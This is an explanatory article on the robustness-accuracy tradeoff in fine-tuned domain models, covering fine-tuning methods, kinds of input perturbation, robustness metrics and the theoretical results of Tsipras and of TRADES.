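# The robustness-accuracy tradeoff in fine-tuning domain models

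## Clean accuracy, perturbed inputs and fine-tuning

The robustness-accuracy tradeoff is a tension between a machine-learning model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy when those inputs are changed in ways that should not matter. It often arises in models adapted to a specialised field. Suppose a language model with extra training on medical examination questions reads a case about a patient with a myocardial infarction and picks the correct next step from five options. Someone then replaces "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", and the model picks a different option, even though the correct answer is the same. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, use this pair of terms as an example of a substitution that should not change a clinical model's output.

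An ordinary test would miss the problem because it measures only clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. If the test set contains only the first wording, this case counts as a success. To find the failure, a tester has to apply a perturbation, a change to the input that should not affect the correct answer, and then measure perturbed accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right after that change.

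Models like this one usually go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, a network learns from a very large, general dataset. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) starts from an image model that had learned to sort 14 million pictures into 21,843 categories. Pretraining produces a set of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues to adjust them on a smaller dataset for a particular task or field. A domain model is one adapted to a specialised field such as medicine or programming. BioMistral, for instance, is a medical version of the general-purpose language model Mistral.

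Some domain models get a second round of pretraining on specialist text before they are fine-tuned for a task, so either stage could be responsible if they become more or less robust. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT to pick out the names of chemicals and diseases. One had already trained on abstracts from PubMed, the medical literature database, and the other on those abstracts plus hospital records.

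### What each fine-tuning method changes

Much of a neural network consists of layers that multiply their input x by a matrix of weights W and add a vector of biases b, giving Wx + b. Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights and biases they train and whether they add new ones.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, divide a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers (its features), and a "head", the last linear layer, which turns that list into an answer. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in both parts, in repeated small steps that reduce the error on the new data. Linear probing leaves the feature extractor unchanged and trains only a new head. A linear probe for chest X-rays can therefore reweigh the features that the pretrained network already computes,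 but it cannot make the network compute new ones. Kumar and colleagues also study LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fully fine-tunes the model from there.

Most methods between these extremes are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for such methods, defines the term broadly as training a small set of parameters, either new ones or a subset of the old ones, while freezing the rest. Developers usually choose this approach to save computing resources. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need about 35 terabytes, while a hundred versions made with its method would need about 354 gigabytes because they share one copy of the original model.

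*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) is the simplest of the family. It trains only the bias vectors b and the task's final classification layer, and leaves every weight matrix W unchanged. In BERT, the biases make up less than 0.1% of all parameters. A bias adds the same amount whatever the input is, so within a single layer BitFit can shift the output up or down but cannot change how strongly the layer responds to any particular feature.

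Adapters are small modules that a developer adds to a network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) add two to every layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each adapter reduces d input numbers to a smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the input. An adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, which start close to zero, so at first the network behaves almost as it did before. Training then changes only the adapters, the final classifier and a few normalisation parameters. Li and colleagues include two related designs in their experiments: Compacter, which assembles the adapter's matrices from smaller pieces to save parameters, and (IA)³, which learns factors that scale the signals inside the network up or down.

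LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trainable matrix to each weight matrix that the developer chooses to adapt. Take a pretrained matrix W with d rows and k columns. Hu and colleagues keep W fixed and train two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

(W + BA)x

in place of Wx. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r: all of its columns are mixtures of the same r columns. In practice a constant, α/r, scales the product. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero when training begins and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. When training ends, the developer can add BA to W once and store the sum. The adapted model then runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, an advantage over adapters, which stay in the network as extra steps.

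GPT-3 has internal vectors of 12,288 numbers, so a square weight matrix of that width has 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 entries. With r = 4, B and A have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, which is one trainable number for every 1,536 in the original matrix. The table compares the methods for a layer of this size that also has a bias vector.

| Method | What training changes | Trainable numbers at this layer |
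|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight and bias | 151,007,232 |
| Linear probing | A new final layer only | 0 |
| BitFit | Biases and the final layer | 12,288 |
| Adapter with m = 64 | A new module after the layer, some normalisation parameters and the final layer | 1,585,216 in the module |
| LoRA with r = 4 | The added matrices B and A | 98,304 |

These parameter counts are a poor guide to how far a model has moved from its pretrained state. LoRA's 98,304 parameters can change all 151 million entries of W + BA, though not independently, while an adapter with sixteen times as many parameters leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

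### Four kinds of perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a small limit called the perturbation budget, ε, to make the model err. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error L(x + δ, y) as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. Li and colleagues use 15 steps and a budget of 1/255. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most one level, which a person would not notice. PGD needs access to the model's internals, although other attacks need only its outputs.

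A corruption is damage to an input that isn't aimed at the model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of how to fine-tune image models for robustness, distinguishes intentional from accidental perturbations and lists eleven accidental ones, including sensor noise, blur, snow, altered contrast and JPEG compression. A blurred X-ray is a typical example. In text, the equivalent is a typing error. Araujo and colleagues altered a sentence about pregnant women with a "heart valve prosthesis". Swapping neighbouring letters produced "herat vavle protshesis", and replacing letters with adjacent keys produced "hea5t valce prosth3sis". They describe both as adversarial attacks, but their procedure picks the letters at random and never checks which typo would hurt the model most, so by the definitions here these are corruptions. The difference matters when comparing results, because an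 attack that searches for the worst change will normally do more damage than a random change of the same size.

Meaning-preserving rewordings change a text's phrasing without introducing errors. They can replace a single term, such as "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack". *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also replaces "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea" and "5 mg" with "five mg". Rewordings can also change a whole sentence, such as by moving a question from the active to the passive voice. For a model that reads X-rays, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) pairs "Is there a pneumothorax?" with "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?"

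It is hard to ensure that a rewording preserves the meaning, and when it doesn't, a model may be right to change its answer. Automatic synonym tools easily make mistakes. One example from Alkaeed and colleagues replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Araujo and colleagues give "potassium warfarin", one particular salt of the drug, as an example of a synonym for "warfarin". Software that scores sentence similarity can also miss changes in meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar, so they require each version to logically imply the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan apply a similar rule to yes/no questions, keeping a paraphrase only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This excludes pairs such as "Is there X?"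 and "Can X be ruled out?", where a consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model may learn to recognise objects in photographs and then have to recognise them in sketches, one of the shifts that Li and colleagues test. Shift can occur between hospitals too, since the X-rays in *PSF-Med* come from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi, and a model fine-tuned on images from one city can be given images from the other two. Kumar and colleagues call test data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a new source out-of-distribution.

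Shift differs from the other three because the inputs usually aren't edited versions of earlier ones. A blurred X-ray has a sharp original, and a reworded question has a first wording, so a tester can compare the model's answers to the two versions. An X-ray from Hanoi has no matching original in a Boston collection. The tester can compare accuracy on the two collections but can't check whether the model changed its answer, and accuracy may fall partly because the new cases are harder.

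### Three claims that share the name "tradeoff"

The claim that fine-tuning trades robustness for accuracy can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not apply to the others. Each version of the claim also needs to specify the kind of perturbation, since a model could be robust to blur but vulnerable to PGD.

One claim, the *tradeoff over training*, is that a single model's clean accuracy rises while its robustness falls over some stretch of fine-tuning. Testing this requires measuring the same model repeatedly during one run. Li and colleagues measure both quantities every 50 steps for the first 700 training steps, because a model can adapt to a new dataset within a few passes through it, and testing only at the end of each pass would miss early changes. They start from the hypothesis that the features from pretraining are fairly hard to attack, and that as a model fits its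 new data, it comes to rely on features that predict well but that an attacker can easily disturb.

A second claim, the *tradeoff by setting*, is about what a developer can choose. Some setting exists that buys robustness at the price of accuracy, or the reverse. The clearest case is TRADES, a form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns). In the version that *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses, the quantity to minimise is

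error on the clean input + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed input).

At β = 0 the second term disappears, leaving ordinary training. As β rises, training puts more weight on giving the same prediction for both inputs and less on getting the clean one right. To show such a tradeoff, an experimenter has to train several models that differ only in the chosen setting, which could also be the learning rate, LoRA's rank r or the length of training. Training length connects the two claims, because if a model loses robustness late in its run, a developer can preserve some of it by stopping early.

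The *tradeoff across models* is the claim that, among a set of trained models, the more accurate ones are less robust. Sadanandan and Behzadan make this kind of comparison, reporting each model's accuracy alongside its rate of changed answers. Alkaeed and colleagues narrow the comparison by matching medical models with general-purpose ones of the same family and similar size, such as BioMistral with Mistral. Even matched models can differ in their training data and methods, so a pattern across models does not by itself establish its cause.

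Accuracy and robustness can trade off during fine-tuning even when the more accurate of two finished models is also the more robust. In an invented example, model A starts fine-tuning at 70% clean accuracy and 50% perturbed accuracy, and finishes at 80% and 40%. Model B, which had better pretraining, starts at 80% and 60%, and finishes at 90% and 50%. Both models gain ten points of clean accuracy and lose ten points of perturbed accuracy, but B finishes higher on both measures. A hospital choosing between the finished models therefore gives up neither accuracy nor robustness by taking B, although B's developers might have released a more robust model if they had stopped fine-tuning sooner.

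## How the tradeoff is measured

Showing that accuracy and robustness conflict requires a metric for each. The usual accuracy metric is clean accuracy, but robustness has several metrics, and two testers with the same data can disagree about whether a tradeoff exists because they chose different ones.

### Scores for a single perturbation

Take n test inputs. Input xᵢ has the correct answer yᵢ and a perturbed version x′ᵢ, and f(x) is the model's answer to x. The basic scores are:

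- clean accuracy A = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n
- perturbed accuracy P = (number of inputs with f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ) / n
- absolute drop = A − P, in percentage points
- relative drop = (A − P) / A
- flip rate = (number of inputs with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)) / n

Here are the first four for two invented models.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
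| Perturbed accuracy | 72% | 63% | A |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 7 points | B |
| Relative drop | 20% | 10% | B |

The two models show a tradeoff only if robustness means a small drop in accuracy under perturbation, because A is more accurate but has the larger drop. If robustness means high accuracy on perturbed inputs, A is better on both measures. A clinic with messy notes should choose A, which gets nine more cases in every hundred right even when all of them are perturbed. The drop is still useful because it measures how far a clean test overstates performance on messy inputs.

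In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 downloadable models on sorting voice-assistant requests into 60 categories. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points. With typos, the two models scored roughly 60.1% and 61.1%, a difference of five requests in the 500 tested, although the second model is about nine times as robust when measured by the drop in accuracy. The test used only one random set of typos.

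Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can also lead to different conclusions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to a prompt affect eight language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos lowered accuracy by 9.32 points for both GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. That drop is 13% of GPT-5's clean accuracy of 73.97% and 21% of Llama's 43.48%.

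Neither the absolute nor the relative drop reliably measures the robustness of a very weak model. A model that is always wrong has an absolute drop of zero and an undefined relative drop. A model that always picks the first of four options scores about 25% with or without the perturbation, and its flip rate is also zero. Ganesh and colleagues therefore discuss robustness only for the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30%. One of the excluded models scored 0.000 because its reasoning used up the 20-token limit before it reached an answer.

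The gap between accuracy on clean and perturbed questions can mislead when measuring the effect of fine-tuning, because a general-purpose model may start close to chance on a specialist task. Suppose a model scores 27% on clean questions and 26% on perturbed ones before fine-tuning, and 75% and 65% afterwards. Its accuracy on perturbed questions has risen by 39 points, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 10, which looks like a loss of robustness.

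The flip rate counts changed answers that don't show up in the accuracy drop. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, a perturbation turns 80 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy falls by (80 − 60)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, but 140 answers have changed, so the flip rate is 14%. If some wrong answers had also changed to different wrong answers, the flip rate would be higher, but the accuracy drop would still be 2 points.

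*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on a software library of text perturbations, reports that swapping commonly confused words flipped around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

Another option is to look only at the items that the model got right at first:

clean-success retention = (inputs right in both versions) / (inputs right in the clean version)

If the model in the 1,000-item example originally got 800 right, it still gets 720 of those right, so its retention is 90% even though its relative drop is only 2.5%. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses retention to evaluate AI agents that read charts on web pages. When a misleading chart replaced the normal one, even the best agents failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved with the normal chart. The correlation between clean accuracy and retention was −0.07, so the more accurate agents were neither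 more nor less robust by this measure.

### Scores for many variants

A tester who has several variants of each input can count an input as right only if the model gets every variant right:

worst-case accuracy = (number of inputs with f(v) = yᵢ for every variant v of xᵢ) / n

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples for which a model is correct on every input within the perturbation budget. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, applied the idea to video, scoring each model on the worst frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood.

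Romanou and colleagues use a milder worst-case measure. They compute average accuracy under each perturbation and report the drop to the lowest average. If a model scores 80% on each of two rewordings but fails a different fifth of the questions each time, the lowest average is 80%, while worst-case accuracy, which counts only questions answered correctly in both rewordings, is 60%. Adding variants can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the score is comparable only between models tested on the same variants.

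The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from one wording to the next. For accuracies a₁ to aₖ on k wordings, with mean ā, it is

s = √[ Σ(aⱼ − ā)² / (k − 1) ]

*Brittlebench* tested the language model Qwen3 8B on three sets of paraphrased questions. The model scored 78.3%, 77.9% and 78.1%, a standard deviation of 0.2 points. When the testers instead padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, it scored 62.0%, 78.5% and 76.9%, a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Like the drop, the standard deviation misses changes that cancel out, so a model that gets 80% on every wording has a standard deviation of zero even if it fails different questions each time.

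To capture those changes, Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score. Let pᵢ be the share of variants of question i that the model gets right, and ā its accuracy over all questions and variants. For a single benchmark the score is

brittleness = [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / [ā(1 − ā)]

The score is the share of the total variance in correctness that arises between variants of the same question. A model with 50% accuracy scores 0 if it gets the same half of the questions right on every variant, and 1 if it gets every question right on half its variants. In the experiments, the score was about one half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures may be somewhat too high because each model answered each variant only once, so random variation between runs counts as brittleness. The score also does not count changes from one wrong answer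 to another.

Because brittleness is a ratio, it can make an accurate model look worse. Suppose two models are each unstable on 10 questions in 100, getting half the variants of those questions right. The first model always gets the other 90 questions right, while the second always gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first model's brittleness is 53% and the second's is 10%. The difference comes entirely from the denominator, since a model that is nearly always right has little variance to divide by.

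### The area under the Pareto frontier

Li and colleagues compare whole fine-tuning methods, rather than single models, by plotting the clean accuracy and robust accuracy of each model version saved during a run. They discard every version that another one beats on both measures. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier, and the method's score is the area under this frontier after its two ends are extended to the axes.

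Suppose a run has versions with (robust accuracy, clean accuracy) of (0.10, 0.90), (0.20, 0.85), (0.25, 0.70) and (0.15, 0.80). The second beats the fourth on both measures, so the fourth drops out. If the frontier is drawn as steps, with the m remaining points in order of rising robust accuracy r and r₀ = 0, the area is

Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × aⱼ = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.21

A larger area means that the method achieves better combinations of clean and robust accuracy overall, but a developer can't tell from it what those combinations are. A single model with 90% clean and 20% robust accuracy has a stepped area of 0.18, and so does one with 60% and 30%. Saving more versions can also increase the area, so a fair comparison has to check every method equally often, as Li and colleagues did.

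### Effective robustness and its correction

Without matched pairs of inputs, a tester studying distribution shift has only a model's accuracy on the standard test set and its accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues give an example of how this makes robustness hard to compare. One model falls from 80% to 75%, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

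Their answer, in 2020, was to ask how well a model does under shift compared with other models of the same clean accuracy. They plotted 78 ordinary image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a shifted test set, and fitted a line. Writing β(x) for the shifted accuracy that this line predicts from clean accuracy x, they define

effective robustness ρ = (accuracy under shift) − β(clean accuracy)

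If the line predicts 70% for the first model and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points.

The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, such as logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found such lines for many shifts. Between the image dataset CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Training longer or changing the training settings moved models along the line, so clean accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together.

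A model can have a high ρ and still be less accurate on shifted data than the same design without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one of the video tests. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. They had lost so much clean accuracy that the line predicted low accuracy for them on the video test, and they exceeded that prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a model with the intervention and the same design without it.

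The method also depends on the line fitting well. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relationship negative.

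A more serious correction came from Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Earlier work had credited CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, with unusually high effective robustness. Shi and colleagues compared some of them with models trained on ImageNet. The CLIP models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but less robust when it was accuracy on a test set made from their own training data. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line underpredicts its accuracy under shift.

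Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting shifted accuracy from both test sets at once:

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹( w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b )

where x and y are the two accuracies and w₁, w₂ and b come from the fit. The average advantage of CLIP models fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for one training collection, LAION, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for another, YFCC.

Fine-tuned domain models are exposed to the same error because they learn from two datasets. The correction requires knowing both, but developers often keep their pretraining data private. Testers still use the simpler version. For example, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compares pretrained models with a line fitted to models that had no pretraining. Controlling for clean accuracy remains useful within one family of models. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers lost less accuracy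 under shift, but their higher clean accuracy explained the difference.

### The strength of the attack

Robust accuracy measures a model's worst-case performance over more altered versions of each input than anyone can test. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even if each could only stay the same or change by one level, there would be 3 to the power of 150,528 versions. An attack searches a tiny fraction of them. Any error it finds shows that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a better attack might find errors it missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

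Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, but only 20 of those would stay correct under every change within the budget, so its true robust accuracy is 20%. Random noise might cause errors on 5 of the 90, giving an estimate of 85%, while PGD might cause errors on 65, giving a much closer estimate of 25%.

A weak attack can also distort comparisons between models. If one form of training leaves the error almost flat around each input, PGD has no clear direction to follow, and the model can look robust until an attacker tries another method. Testers can reduce this risk by running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. Li and colleagues used only PGD, with steps of a quarter of the budget, which let the attack cross the whole permitted range. They left adaptive attacks, designed for a particular model, to future work.

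Raising the budget ε also makes an attack stronger, but the test then measures robustness to larger changes in the input. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models' robust accuracy at three budgets with their scores on other benchmarks, and some of the correlations changed considerably as ε rose. Scores on benchmarks of how closely a model's behaviour matches people's were often negatively correlated with robust accuracy at the middle and highest budgets. A tradeoff at one budget is therefore weak evidence of a tradeoff at another.

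### Whether the right answer has stayed the same

A perturbation that changes the right answer distorts all of these scores if the tester keeps the old answer key. For example, if "has chest pain" becomes "denies chest pain", a model that correctly changes its answer is marked wrong, while one that ignores the verb is marked right. If 5% of the perturbations change the right answer, a perfect model scores 95% and appears to drop 5 points. Such errors can create a tradeoff by penalising the models that respond most accurately to changes in meaning.

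How often automatic edits fail depends on the kind of edit and on what counts as a failure. Romanou and colleagues counted an edit as a failure if the original answer was no longer correct or necessary information was missing. They checked the four kinds of edit most likely to fail: typos, deleted minor words, merged words and split words. A language model judge found 5 failures in 2,400 edits, and it agreed with human experts on 94% of the cases they also labelled. The failures involved crucial words, such as a split in "greater than" or the loss of "of" from a statement about quantities.

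Tran asked a stricter question, whether the two texts mean the same thing. The judge, again a language model, accepted every change to formatting, padding, and conventions such as date styles, but only 74% of word-level edits. It accepted an average of 67% across all the perturbations that Tran intended to preserve meaning. Some of the rejected perturbations are still valid, because adding an emotional opening changes a message without changing the answer to its question. The judge was also sometimes too lenient, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

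Rewordings by language models can change the meaning more subtly. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) told two models to write nine variations of each of 11,469 trivia questions without changing the meaning. One of their examples changes "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to "At which geographical location". The expected answer is still Khartoum, but describing the confluence is also a reasonable answer to the new question. The two-way logical check that Alkaeed and colleagues apply to clinical text would reject this pair, since a geographical location need not be a city.

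A perturbation also has to change the input to test robustness. Ganesh and colleagues found that converting requests to lower case lowered the scores of all 28 models by exactly 0.0 points, which is what would happen if the requests were already in lower case. Tran guards against this by measuring how many characters each edit alters.

### How rankings change with the perturbation

The ranking of a set of models depends on which perturbation the tester picks, even when all the options are valid. In the *Brittlebench* experiments, a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though some of these changes were small. Romanou and colleagues measured them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places. When the prompts contained no worked examples, splitting words and adding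 spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.88 and 0.91, respectively. Padding the prompt with blank lines or quotation marks reordered the models much more, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.67.

Two models from the same family, Qwen3, show how far this can go.

| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 75.7% |
| Padded with spaces | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Padded with blank lines | 76.9% | 76.1% |
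| Padded with quotation marks | 62.0% | 68.5% |

The larger model leads by almost 7 points with added spaces and trails by more than 6 with added quotation marks. A tester who used only one kind of padding could find the more accurate model either more or less robust, depending on the kind. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues recomputed the worst padding drop on random resamples of the six benchmarks, the 95% range was 10 to 24 points for the larger model and 5 to 11 for the smaller.

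The size of the drop also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level perturbations cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they cut it only from 53.8% to 50.5%. Much of the drop in programming occurred because the models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run even where the logic was right.

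## Mathematical proofs that accuracy and robustness can conflict

A proof can settle whether a better training method would have kept a network from becoming less robust as it became more accurate, which experiments alone can't do. The data must be simple enough to work out the best result any classifier could achieve. Mathematicians choose what kind of data to assume, and most of the disagreement over these proofs is about whether real data are like that.

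### One strong feature and many weak ones

The standard example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. A recent text on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still uses it to state the tradeoff. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- a strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
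- d weak features, each from the normal distribution N(ηy, 1), a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right about 54% of the time. The average of all 900 weak features has the same mean, 0.1y, but a standard deviation of 1/√900 = 1/30, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

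An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, the mean it would have under the opposite label. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. No single weak feature looks unusual, since each one already varies by about 1 from input to input. A change of 0.2 can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so the classifier that uses it alone still scores 95%.

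A classifier could also combine the two kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any such classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an attack with ε ≥ 2η.

The proof needs only two error rates. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

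clean error = pu + (1 − p)v

After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier errs on such clean inputs at rate v. There are only two labels, so the answer that would be an error on the clean input is the right answer on the attacked one. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right at rate u on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. This gives

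accuracy under attack = pv + (1 − p)u

If the clean error is at most δ, robust accuracy is highest when u = 0 and v = δ/(1 − p), so it can't exceed δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, v is at most 20%, and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

| Clean accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

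A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the 95% in the top row. Raising clean accuracy four points above that lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points. The argument doesn't depend on the amount of training data or on the model's size or design, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p.

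### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. It equals the absolute drop from clean to robust accuracy. The earlier model, with 90% clean and 20% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 70%. The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove a conflict, which arises only when reducing one error increases the other.

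Zhang and colleagues give an example of this. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and this interval consists of stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy, labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is 0%. But every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

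The conflict depends on the width of the stripes. If they were ten times as wide as ε, only the outer tenth on each side of a stripe would be within ε of the neighbouring stripe. The Bayes classifier would then have a robust error of about 20%, and would beat the constant answer on both accuracy and robustness.

TRADES, the form of adversarial training introduced earlier, puts a weight on the second part of the sum. A count of errors doesn't change smoothly as the parameters change, which makes it very hard to minimise, so Zhang and colleagues replace both parts with smooth quantities. They prove that the resulting sum is an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. In practice, training minimises

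L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the largest value of L(f(x), f(x′)) for any x′ within ε of x

where L measures disagreement and f(x) is the model's output. The weight 1/λ is the β of the earlier description. For each training input, the method adds a tiny amount of random noise, because at x itself the disagreement is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD then moves x′ to increase the disagreement, and the parameters take a step that reduces the whole sum. The second term never uses the label, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled inputs.

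Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

Raising the weight in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. These results show the tradeoff only for TRADES, and a different method might do better on both measures.

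### Whether the attack changes the right answer

In the stripes example, the attack changes the input so that the other label becomes correct. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls this a relevant perturbation, while an irrelevant one leaves the true class unchanged. A tester who keeps the old label after a relevant perturbation, as in the chest-pain example, marks a perfect classifier wrong.

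The Tsipras construction has a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the attack has brought the average of the 900 weak features to −0.1. Among unaltered inputs with those values, the label −1 is more than three million times as common as +1. An observer who knew the whole distribution but saw only the altered input would therefore answer −1. The scoring would count that as an error only because the construction fixes the label before the attack.

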